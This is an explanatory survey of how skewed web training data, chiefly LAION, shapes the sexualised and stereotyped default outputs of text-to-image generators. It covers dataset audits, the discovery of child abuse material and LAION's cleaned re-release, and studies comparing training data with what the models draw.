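# Skewed training data in image generators: how it weakens safety steering, and what data curation can and cannot fix

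## How an image generator learns its defaults, and where safety measures act

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, the FLUX models and the image tools inside ChatGPT. Developers train these machine-learning systems on very large collections of captioned images, and the collections behind the first widely used generators came from the public web. Some content, above all sexualised images of women, is far more common on the web than in life, and some words appear beside such images far more often than a person typing those words would expect. Training-set skew is the presence of either kind of imbalance in the training images.

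The skew matters for safety because a generator tends to reproduce it when a prompt doesn't specify otherwise. Many safety measures try to correct the generator after training, so they have to counteract any tendencies it has already learned from the data.

### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or a close relative, flow-matching models. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), on an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sets out the flow-matching recipe. Take an image $x_0$ from the training set and a field of random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size. Pick a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and blend the two:

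$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the blend is the clean image and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. A neural network $v_\theta$ receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the caption $c$, and outputs an estimate of the direction that leads from the image to the noise, which is $\epsilon - x_0$. Training adjusts the network to make the squared error of that estimate as small as possible, on average over images, noise and values of $t$:

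$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\rVert^2$$

To generate an image, the software runs this process backwards. It starts with fresh noise, uses the user's prompt as the caption, and follows the network's directions in small steps from $t=1$ to $t=0$, the finished picture. Older diffusion models work in much the same way but are described differently. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023), the network estimates the noise in an image, and the software subtracts a little of it at each step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as different descriptions of one process that turns noise into data.

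Minimising the squared error teaches the network to reproduce the proportions of its training data, and no term in the loss depends on whether a picture is acceptable. When $t$ is close to 1, the blend holds almost no information about which of many training images lies under the noise. The error is then smallest if the network outputs the average of all the candidate directions, each weighted by how probable its image is. A type of image that makes up a third of the training examples for a caption gets a third of the weight. If the software follows those averaged directions from many random starting points, about a third of the runs end at pictures of that type.

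An image generator is usually described as learning a distribution $p_\theta(x_0|c)$, the probability of each possible image given the prompt. This distribution approximates what *Self-Evaluation Unlocks Any-Step Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) calls the "real data distribution", which can only mean the distribution of the images that the developer collected. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) says more exactly that the samples align with the distribution of the training dataset.

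Rare content does not simply drop out either. Lai and colleagues show that under the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of misfit between model and data, a model incurs an infinite penalty if it gives zero probability to something the data contain. Diffusion losses are related but not identical to this measure, and a finite network smooths over a good deal, but training still pushes the model to cover everything in the collection, including the parts its owner would rather not have.

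### Default output

Suppose that a training set holds 1,000 images with the caption "dancer" and that 300 of them are sexualised (the figures are invented). A model that faithfully reproduces these proportions will draw about 30 sexualised pictures if it receives the prompt "dancer" a hundred times, although the user didn't ask for them. This is default output, which is what a model draws for whatever the prompt leaves unspecified. The prompt "dancer" also doesn't specify an age, a skin colour, a costume, a room or a camera angle, so the model has to fill in all of them. A longer prompt specifies more. "Dancer in a heavy winter coat" corresponds to a different and much smaller group of training images, in which the sexualised share is presumably close to zero.

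Unlike the faithful model, actual models have to pool images across captions, because few captions occur a thousand times. This pooling happens through the text encoder, which turns the prompt into the numbers that condition the image model. Captions with similar numbers share what the network learns from their images, so images captioned "ballerina" and "stripper" will affect what the model produces for "dancer". Most generators also use guidance, a setting that exaggerates the prompt's influence on each step and, as Lai and colleagues note, typically reduces diversity. Guidance should amplify whatever distinguishes a word's images from images in general. If sexualised pictures are unusually common under "dancer", their share of the output could end up well above 30%.

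### Where the captions come from

The best-documented web collections are those of LAION, a German non-profit that publishes lists of image links with captions, not the images themselves. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the largest was made. The team started from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose monthly snapshots each cover around 3 billion pages, and searched the pages' code for image tags with alt-text, the short text shown when an image cannot load. Their software downloaded the images and threw out pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data.

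LAION filtered its image-text pairs mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture and a text each into a list of numbers and scores how similar the two lists are. LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English text.

The resulting dataset was too large for people to check pair by pair. In *Models All The Way Down*, an investigation of LAION-5B, Buschek and Thorp calculate that looking at each image for one second would take 781 years of full-time work. They also found that raising the cut-off by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million more pairs, 16% of the set. The score measures only whether the text matches the image, so a pornographic image with an accurate caption passes.

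LAION ran classifiers for pornographic and otherwise harmful material, but Schuhmann and colleagues attached the results as tags and left the images in, so that each developer could decide whether to use them. DataComp, a later collection built in a similar way, discards flagged images and texts at the start, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). The developers of the early Stable Diffusion kept the images LAION had tagged. They first trained on the whole English part of LAION, Schramowski and colleagues report, and then on subsets of high-resolution and "aesthetic" images.

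Alt-text is a poor description of an image, mostly because few of the people who write it are trying to describe one. It is meant for blind users' screen readers, but search engines read it too. Buschek and Thorp report that under 40% of images on the web have any. About 140 million pairs in LAION-5B come from Shopify, a platform for online shops, whose merchants often write alt-text to rank higher in Google's results. Another 72 million come from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, which seems to fill the field automatically with words from the slides. One of Buschek and Thorp's examples, "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", names a product and a shop but not who or what else is in the image.

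Developers first worried about this because it made generators disobedient. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, suspected that noisy and inaccurate captions were the reason models ignored words in a prompt, and OpenAI trained on detailed machine-written captions instead. But poor captions also set defaults. If the 300 sexualised pictures in the example all carry the bare caption "dancer", the model learns that the bare word covers them. Had each caption mentioned the lingerie or the pose, those 300 would belong to the longer descriptions and the plain prompt would draw mainly on the other 700. The images are the same in both cases and the default is different. (The separation would not be clean, since similar captions share what the network learns.)

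LAION is only a partial guide to the training sets of 2026. EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is the one for FLUX 3. The company reports using more than a billion images from open collections, commercial agreements and the output of its own earlier models. It says it filtered for safety and did no crawling of its own. It does not give the proportion from each source or a breakdown of what the images show, so nobody outside the company can work out the skew. Images generated by earlier models also carry over those models' defaults unless someone rebalances them.

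### Seven places to intervene

Between the raw data and the user's screen, a developer who wants a different default, or fewer unsafe pictures, can act at these points:

1. The data. Data curation is any deliberate change to the training set before training. It includes filtering (removing images that a classifier flags), reweighting (making some images count more than others), deduplication and recaptioning.
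2. The text encoder. Developers often take it ready-made and leave it frozen while they train the image model, as Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, did. They can choose an encoder with safety training of its own, such as Safe-CLIP, so that unsafe phrases produce different numbers. Whatever they choose brings associations from its own training data, which a filter on the image collection never touches.
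3. The image model's training. The developer decides what the network sees last and for how long. The early Stable Diffusion finished on pictures that an automatic predictor had scored as attractive.
4. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of images. Some methods erase a named concept, and others train towards pictures that human raters prefer.
5. The prompt. Software can refuse a request or rewrite it before the image model receives it.
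6. The generation steps. Inference-time steering changes what a trained model produces while it generates, without changing its weights, the numbers that training has set. Safety guidance, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced, is steering that pushes each step away from a described unsafe concept. The push comes from the model's own associations with the words of that description, so it depends on the training data as well.
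7. The finished image. A separate classifier inspects the picture and withholds it if it looks unsafe. Stable Diffusion's original software has one.

Commercial services combine several of these measures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists classifiers on the training data, a language model that checks the request against policy, and a monitor that examines the input text and images and, as a last check, the generated picture before the user sees it.

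### What survives the release of the weights

Users of a hosted service have no direct access to any of these components. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the parameters, so it matters where a safeguard sits.

Data curation, how the model is trained and the developer's fine-tuning all shape the model's weights, so every copy carries their effects. A safety-trained text encoder is also distributed with the model, but as a separate component. If it is a modified version of a public encoder, a user may be able to restore the original, provided the image model still works with the original's output. Prompt filters, safety guidance and the final classifier are software around the model, so a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out.

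Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) explains that the licences for the company's most capable open-weight models require filters during use. Two of its smaller FLUX.2 models carry Apache 2.0, a general open-source licence without that condition. Under either licence, the company cannot recall copies after a weakness is discovered.

Anyone who downloads a model can also fine-tune it, which can undo safety measures built into the weights. Black Forest Labs expects its mitigations to be harder to undo than those of other models, but says its evaluation could not directly measure this.

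### Unsafe content and stereotype

Skewed training data produces two problems that people often discuss together: unsafe content, such as nudity the user did not request, and demographic stereotypes, such as drawing surgeons as men. Schramowski and colleagues expected a model trained on LAION to reflect both links between gender and occupation and the ways images on the web commonly depict things, because both are in the data.

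The remedies differ, though. A nude picture sent to someone who wanted a portrait is a fault in itself, so a classifier can flag it and a filter can remove similar images from the training set. If a generator draws nineteen male surgeons out of twenty, none of the nineteen pictures is objectionable. The fault is in the ratio, which a filter that examines one image at a time cannot detect. Changing the ratio requires reweighting the training data, or a later measure with the same effect, and a target to aim for. The data do not determine whether that target should be the share of women among surgeons today, their share in the user's country, or an even split.

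Sexualised images of women are part of both problems, and fixing one can make the other worse. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, all captioned "person", and a filter removes 300 pictures of women and 50 of men. That leaves 700 and 950, which unintentionally lowers the share of women produced by the prompt "person" from half to about 42%. To restore the even split, the developer would have to give each remaining picture of a woman about 1.36 times the weight of a picture of a man.

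## Audits of the training sets

Most developers keep their training images private. LAION put its image lists online, so outside researchers have mostly measured training-set skew in LAION's datasets.

### LAION's unsafe-content score

LAION made the first measurement itself. Its team built a classifier that takes the list of numbers CLIP produces for an image and returns a score between 0 and 1, which LAION calls p_unsafe. A high score means the image is probably pornographic or sexualised ("not safe for work", or NSFW). A second classifier, Q16, is used to flag other disturbing content, such as violence and degradation. Schuhmann and colleagues report that 3% of the 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B, or about 175 million, were classified as NSFW. This percentage is a contamination rate, the share of training images that a stated classifier labels unsafe.

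LAION kept the flagged pictures partly to encourage research on dataset curation. It also advised against building products on the set, but Buschek and Thorp point out that developers largely ignored this warning.

It is hard to say how far to trust the 3% figure. When LAION tested the classifier on 3,000 hand-labelled images, the classifier got 96.1% of them right, according to *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023). But if 3% of a collection is unsafe, a classifier that marks every image as safe will be right 97% of the time. A developer who wants to delete the flagged images needs to know how many sexual images the classifier misses and how many harmless ones it flags, and neither can be worked out from a single accuracy figure.

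### Sexual images by caption word

Even an exact overall rate would be a poor guide to what a model draws for a particular prompt. As with "dancer", what matters is the share of sexual images among those whose captions contain the word. Bayes' rule connects this share to the overall one. For a word $w$,

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid w) = P(\text{unsafe})\times\frac{P(w\mid\text{unsafe})}{P(w)}$$

To find the share of a word's images that are unsafe, multiply the overall unsafe share by the ratio of the word's frequency in unsafe images' captions to its frequency in all captions. If the word is ten times as common in the captions of unsafe images, an overall share of 3% becomes 30% for that word. Rare words are the most easily skewed. Ten thousand pornographic images are only 0.0025% of a set of 400 million, but they can be a third of the images captioned with an uncommon word.

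Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found signs of this in LAION-400M, an earlier list of about 414 million pairs. LAION had set up a public web page that showed the images closest to any phrase typed in. Using the version of 12 September 2021, the researchers searched for the innocuous words "big", "small", "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "aunty", "mummy" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother). Every search returned images that clearly came from pornographic sites. Some images showed rape, and others were doctored pictures of female celebrities.

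Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that the search page could have caused some of this, because it used CLIP to find the images closest to a phrase. So they also checked the captions directly. For each of three words, they collected every caption containing it and counted how many also had one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult", in the caption or the web address. They also gave LAION's own label for these matches, which in the 400-million set was "unlikely", "unsure" or "NSFW". The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

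| Word | Captions with the word | Also with a sexual term | LAION label "NSFW" among those | "NSFW" or "unsure", as a share of all captions with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 | at least 7.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 | at least 17.6% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 | at least 6.8% |

LAION had announced that less than 1% of the set was NSFW. The shares of 16% to 34% were measured differently, by counting keywords without inspecting the images. A plain text search for "hot" also finds "photo" and "hotel", and Birhane and colleagues don't say whether they excluded partial words. They also don't report the same search for a comparison word such as "teacher".

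LAION's label allows a rough like-for-like comparison. It marks at least 2.4% of the "Latina" captions as NSFW, well above the announced rate for the whole set, and at least 1.6% of the "nun" captions. For "desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, the figure is only at least 0.5%, so the evidence of skew for that word depends on the keywords and the "unsure" group. These figures are minimums because the published label counts cover only captions with a sexual term. Both measures show a skew under "Latina", but its size could be anything from a few per cent to more than a quarter.

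These words probably attract sexual images because of who writes the captions. Pornographic sites have an incentive to put ethnicities and costumes in their alt-text so that they turn up in searches. A newspaper captioning a photograph of a Colombian minister will usually give her name and office. The web has plenty of ordinary pictures of Latina women, but few of them are labelled "Latina".

LAION's CLIP filter may have skewed the data further. Birhane and colleagues used CLIP to score two captions they had written for a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The accurate one, which called it a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag, scored 0.28. A caption about a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. The cut-off for LAION-400M was 0.30, so only the second caption would have passed. The example shows that the filter could favour a demeaning caption, but not how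 often it did.

### Hateful captions in the larger set

The 2021 audit also found harmless pictures whose captions contained slurs or sexual terms. An image classifier does not filter these out because it processes only the picture.

In their 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues measured whether hateful captions became more common as LAION grew. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. Pysentimiento, an open-source program trained to detect misogyny and racism, scored each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. A caption failed if any of the three scores was above 0.5. The failure rate was 0.298% in the smaller set and 0.344% in the larger one, an increase of about 15%. The audit's headline figure of 12.26% is a conservative estimate, calculated from the bottom of the confidence interval for the larger set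 and the top of the interval for the smaller.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse. The increase looks solid, since it appears across the 160 files that make up the two sets, but it is less clear that scale caused it. LAION had also relaxed the CLIP cut-off for English pairs from 0.30 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, and add that LAION may have drawn more heavily on poorer parts of the web archive the second time. Because the two datasets differ in several ways, comparing them can't show which difference caused the increase.

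About 6.3% of images with a p_unsafe score of 0.5 or more had captions that the program rated as probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. Such captions are thus about 26 times as common among the flagged images, and a model that trains on these pairs can learn to associate the two. If 3% of images are flagged, filtering them out would remove many of the hateful captions but leave more than half, because far more images pass the filter.

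All of these results depend on how one program scores hate. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which many readers would call partisan politics. Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on how well the program performs on different varieties of English, and they ask others to repeat the comparison with different tools.

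### Whose faces are in the set

In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) counted the people in the pictures, which neither of the two audits above did. They used the version of the dataset that LAION re-released in 2024. They tried 1,004,277 links from its English and multilingual parts and retrieved 464,161 images, in which a face detector found 79,902 faces of usable size. Two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, estimated the age, gender and race of each face, and a third estimated its expression.

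Most of the faces were male: 57% to 61% according to FairFace and over 70% according to DeepFace. Both programs put the White share at 50% to 60% and found a concentration of people aged 20 to 39. So LAION doesn't contain too many women overall. The women it does contain are disproportionately young. To measure such overlaps the researchers used a statistic called Ducher's Z. When two traits occur together more often than chance would predict, it is

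$$Z=\frac{p_{gy}-p_g\,p_y}{\min(p_g,p_y)-p_g\,p_y}$$

where $p_g$ and $p_y$ are the shares of faces with each trait and $p_{gy}$ is the share with both. The top line is the excess over chance and the bottom line is the largest excess possible, so 0 means no association and 1 means complete overlap. (A matching formula runs down to −1 when the traits occur together less often than chance.) For "female" and "aged 20 to 29", Z was 0.35 with FairFace's estimates. Men were over-represented among angry faces, at 0.42, and women among happy ones, at 0.19.

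The confidence intervals around these values are narrow, about 0.01 either way, but they account only for sampling error and not for the programs' mistakes. On its own benchmark, FairFace picks the right age band 60% of the time. It gets race right for 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of others. The two programs also disagree on some results. Women are over-represented below age 30 according to FairFace and below 40 according to DeepFace, and Black women are slightly over-represented according to one program and under-represented according to the other. Both programs show more young women and more older men than expected by chance. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, though Dominguez-Catena and colleagues warn that the programs may share biases.

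The study provides limited evidence about sexualised images because it leaves out pictures without a face, such as those cropped to a torso. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also didn't examine captions, so their results can't link the young women to any particular word. The results still make it plausible that a model trained on LAION will draw a young woman when a prompt asks only for a woman. The researchers don't predict this, since imbalances in data don't translate directly into imbalances in a model.

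### Child sexual abuse material and the withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023 Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies the misuse of online technology. Searching for such images is illegal for most people, so he needed a method that didn't require anyone at Stanford to see them. He explained it in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

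1. The team took the images that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view the material, checked the matches.
3. The team used the CLIP numbers of confirmed images to find similar ones elsewhere in LAION. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
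4. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, looked for abuse images that no list yet contained, and its top results also went to the Canadian centre.
5. The team compared the file fingerprints in LAION's own records with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This catches only exact copies.

The search covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The true number is almost certainly higher, because about 30% of the links that the team checked were already dead but may have worked when developers downloaded the images for training. Thiel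 told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

Most of the confirmed images had a p_unsafe score above 0.9, so LAION's classifier had already labelled them pornographic, and those labels had stayed in the dataset files. LAION also ran a separate filter for illegal content, which used CLIP to look for concepts from a list of keywords. Thiel thought some of the keywords were poorly chosen, such as "underaged", a legal category that an image model represents poorly. He also thought a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every known illegal image while it was assembling the dataset.

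LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Thiel says his project began after an outside party raised concerns about the dataset and could get no action. 404 Media reported that public chat messages from LAION's leaders showed they knew in 2021 that such material might end up in their datasets.

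The 1,008 links, out of 5.8 billion, may affect the behaviour of image generators less than their seriousness suggests. Thiel's report says the images probably have some influence, but not necessarily a drastic one beyond what a model can already do by combining sexual activity and children as two separate concepts. To do this, a model needs only legal pornography and ordinary photographs of children, and LAION contains many of both. Thiel was more definite that repeated copies of one image reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. He came to think that deleting a few thousand links was not enough, and that any dataset still in use should undergo larger changes, such as dropping explicit material or pictures of children.

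### The cleaned re-release

Publishing a corrected list would have let anyone compare it with the old one, identify the removed links and use them as a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other links at the same time to hide the illegal ones among them (LAION, 2024).

LAION matched its records against Thiel's list and 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. It found 2,236 matches, including Thiel's 1,008. This number is an upper limit only for images that those organisations had already catalogued. LAION says it refutes claims of many thousands, but it doesn't contradict Thiel's larger estimate, which allows for images that nobody had catalogued.

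The re-release, Re-LAION-5B, appeared in August 2024 in two versions. The "research" version leaves out images with a p_unsafe score above 0.95 if their text also contains suspicious keywords, about 65 million pairs or 1.1% of the set. The "research-safe" version leaves out everything above 0.45, about 176 million pairs or 3%. The research version, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues sampled, therefore still contains about 111 million pairs that the stricter rule excludes. Developers who use it avoid the known illegal links but still get much of the sexual skew.

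The research-safe version still depends on LAION's classifier, so it keeps any unsafe images the classifier misses. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image generators, gives a hint of how many there may be. Its developers first dropped 1.29 million LAION images that were absent from the research-safe version. They then ran three other detectors over their whole pool, including images from other sources, and removed anything that even one detector flagged. This removed another 1.19 million images, nearly as many as the first step and about 1% of the pool. Not all of these came from LAION, and some will have been harmless, since removing images on a single detector's flag misses fewer unsafe images but produces more false alarms.

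### What outsiders can still inspect

The Stanford report made further audits harder. Salvaggio (2024) reports in *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* that within two weeks, several websites had closed their tools for searching LAION. Researchers can apply for the re-released lists, but the links keep breaking, and nobody can now reconstruct exactly which images early Stable Diffusion was trained on. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues could retrieve 46% of the images they tried.

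The early generators also finished their training on selected subsets, and none of these audits measured the sexual content of those subsets separately. Buschek and Thorp report that Midjourney, for instance, was fine-tuned on about 600 million LAION images that an automatic predictor had rated as attractive. The predictor was trained partly on ratings from users of AI-art forums, a handful of whom supplied most of the ratings in one of its sources. The subset could be more skewed than LAION as a whole if the predictor gave higher scores to sexualised pictures of women, but it could equally be less skewed.

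Much less public information is available about the training data of commercial models. In 2023 Birhane and colleagues complained that the papers introducing Google's Imagen and Parti withheld critical details of the training data. Thiel told Hendrix he suspected that other generators had the same problem as Stable Diffusion to varying degrees. He said he could examine Stable Diffusion's data only because its makers had been open about it.

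The training summaries that EU law now requires could narrow this gap, but the summary for FLUX 3 doesn't break down what the images show. A developer could publish such a breakdown without releasing any images, for example as a table of common caption words with the share of images flagged under each, before and after filtering. Until developers do, outsiders have to infer the skew in a closed training set from the images the model generates.

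## Tests of what models draw, and how much the data explain

Inferring what is in a model's training data from its pictures is reliable only if the two correspond closely. Researchers can check this for the early versions of Stable Diffusion, because LAION's lists are public and anyone can run the model. They choose a phrase and compare the training images close to it with pictures the model generates from it.

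### "Japanese body"

Schramowski and colleagues found the clearest match between data and output. They put the names of 50 countries into the prompt "[country] body", which is ambiguous but contains no request for unsafe content. Based on ordinary web searches, they expected lightly dressed people in charts of average body shapes, along with flags and other national images.

To examine the data, they used CLIP to find the 100 images closest to each phrase in the English part of LAION-5B. Of the images closest to "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% for the 50 countries. Japan, Indonesia, Thailand and India were among the five countries with the most nude images.

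To test the output, the researchers generated 100 pictures per country with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted a picture as nude only if NudeNet, an open-source detector, found exposed genitals. By this measure, the unsafe output rate (the share of generated images that a classifier labels unsafe) was over 75% for Japan and averaged 35% across countries. The prompt "U.S. american body" produced body charts, as expected. The researchers used the same random seed and settings for every country, so the differences come from the country's name. With 100 pictures, a rate of 75% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, which is far too little to explain the 40-point gap between Japan and the average. Safety guidance reduced the differences between countries but did not eliminate them.

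Japan's rate of nudes is about four times the average in the data and about twice the average in the output. A model that copied the proportions in the 100 nearest images would have drawn fewer nudes for most countries and more for Japan. But those images are a tiny part of what the model learned from. The word "body" probably makes nudes more likely whichever country comes before it, which would raise the average.

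A weakness of the comparison is that both sides depend on CLIP. CLIP chose the nearest images, and Stable Diffusion interprets prompts through CLIP's text encoder. If CLIP links "Japanese" with nudity, the search will return nude images and the generator will tend to draw them, even if pictures with "Japanese" in the caption are no more often nude than others. Schramowski and colleagues also don't report how well the two rankings agree across all 50 countries. Their study shows a strong match for one phrase but can't establish how much of it comes from the captioned images.

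### The same countries with a different prompt

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, found sexualised output by accident while studying what Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws. They generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts, such as "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru". The software's safety filter replaced some images with black squares, most noticeably those of women from Latin America. The researchers then ran the images through a detector that scores each picture in several categories, including "sexy", meaning sexually explicit but not pornographic.

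| Prompt | Average "sexy" score |
|---|---|
| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 |
| Woman from Mexico | 0.62 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 |
| Woman (no country) | 0.26 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 |
| Woman from Japan | 0.13 |
| Man (no country) | 0.04 |

These scores are averages, so 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of the pictures were sexualised. The exact values are also less convincing than the ranking. Ghosh and Caliskan describe the scores as probabilities, but Colombia's averages for "sexy" and "neutral" add up to 1.24, and the UK's score is 0.16 in their table and 0.11 in their text. The safety filter had blocked 17 of the 150 pictures for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, so the scores for those countries are probably too low. When the researchers looked at the images, they found that most pictures of American and European women were headshots,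 while those of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips.

Japan had the most nudity in the first study but has the lowest score for women in this table. The studies used different model versions, detectors and prompts, so we can't tell which difference matters most. The prompt could explain a lot, because "Japanese body" resembles captions on pornographic sites, while "a front-facing photo of a woman from Japan" resembles the caption of a portrait. Either way, the sexualised default is specific to a phrase and a model, so an auditor who tries only one phrase per country can easily miss it.

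Ghosh and Caliskan did not examine the training data, but they think the pattern comes at least partly from LAION. This is consistent with the sexual terms that Birhane and colleagues found beside "Latina" in LAION-400M captions. However, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 had already run automatic filters to remove unsafe images, so Ghosh and Caliskan found the pattern even after filtering.

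### Newer models

In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the newer 3.5 Medium. The prompts asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or White woman or man, with either no adjective or one such as "happy" or "untrustworthy". Each model drew 13,200 pictures. Both models showed women with bare necks, shoulders and cleavage more often than men, whichever adjective the prompt contained. The researchers judged this by eye, and an automatic detector also flagged pictures of women as unsafe more often than pictures of men.

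Stability AI has not published the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but its documentation describes machine-written captions, filters for unsafe images, ranking by aesthetic score and removal of near-duplicates. The difference between women and men therefore persisted even though the data was curated more than version 2.1's.

The default face also changed between versions. Doh and colleagues generated faces with "attractive" or "unattractive" in the prompt, then used CLIP to measure which group the faces from plain prompts resembled more. In version 2.1, plain faces of both sexes were closer to the "unattractive" group. In version 3.5, the women's faces had moved closer to the "attractive" group, but the men's had not. Faces of both sexes also looked younger in version 3.5. Doh and colleagues suspect that curation for quality removes people who don't fit a narrow ideal of beauty. This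 is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the two models also differ in architecture and size.

Human judgements complicate this result. Participants in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) rated generated pictures of women from neutral prompts as less unsuitable for work than those of women from negatively worded prompts, or of men from positively or negatively worded ones. Detectors and people may apply different standards, since a detector can react to a bare shoulder that a person would hardly notice. On this evidence, Stable Diffusion 3.5, which dates from 2024, still shows more skin on women than on men, but it is less certain that viewers would call its ordinary pictures of women sexualised. Doh and colleagues didn't vary nationality, so their study can't show whether the differences between countries have faded.

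There is much more evidence that gender stereotypes persist. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested five open models from the FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 families in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They wrote 3,217 prompts that mention "a person" and an activity, place, object or job, and kept the 2.29 million resulting pictures in which the person's gender was clear. Women made up about 88% of the people in pictures of baby care, 3% of those mowing lawns and 2% of those in football scenes. When a prompt gave only a place, the models mostly drew men.

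The five models, from two companies, produced similar proportions. Training on similar web images could explain this, but so could similar text encoders or a later stage of training.

### Skew from preference scores

One of those later stages adjusts the generator towards making pictures people like. Developers often do this with a reward model, a program that scores each picture for quality, for how well it fits the prompt, or for both. Many reward models learn from records of which pictures people preferred.

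Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what such scores favour. They kept the weights of three fast generators fixed and adjusted only the random noise from which each picture starts, in small steps that raised the reward model's score. The prompts were innocuous, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". One of the reward models, PickScore, was trained on choices made by anonymous users of a web app. When the researchers raised its score, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

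The prompt and the generator did not change, so the increase comes from raising PickScore's score. The generator could draw such pictures only because it had learned to from its training images. Developers usually apply reward models by fine-tuning the generator, which this experiment did not do, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

The team also tested LAION's aesthetic predictor as a reward model. On one of the three generators, the predictor also raised the share of unsafe images more for women than for men. Early Stable Diffusion finished its training on subsets chosen by aesthetic score, so this result is evidence that choosing images that way made the skew worse. The evidence is modest because adjusting the noise can exploit quirks of the predictor that matter less when it ranks existing photographs.

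Reward models can also change who is in the picture. When prompts didn't mention race, optimising with either ImageReward or HPS turned more than 80% of pictures of Black people into pictures that a classifier labelled White. So if a closed model sexualises women or draws mostly White people, the cause may be its preference data rather than its captioned images.

### Two hundred million people in LAION-400M

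A single phrase such as "japanese body" can't show how closely a model follows its data in general. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, made this comparison for thousands of words, but for gender and not for sexual content. They worked as follows:

1. A detection program looked for people in the 376 million LAION-400M images that the team had managed to download by September 2022. After the team dropped figures too small to judge, 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images remained.
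2. Three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, labelled the apparent gender of people in a sample. The team trained a smaller classifier on 100,000 cases, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and ran it on everyone. On two outside test sets the classifier was right 95% and 90% of the time.
3. For each word for a kind of person, such as "sailor" or "client", the team collected the captions containing it. They kept those whose images showed only women or only men, and calculated the share with women.
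4. Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 drew "A picture of a sailor", and so on for every word. The team aimed for 100 pictures per word that each showed one person of clear gender, and again calculated the share of women. They give the total as 742,000 images.

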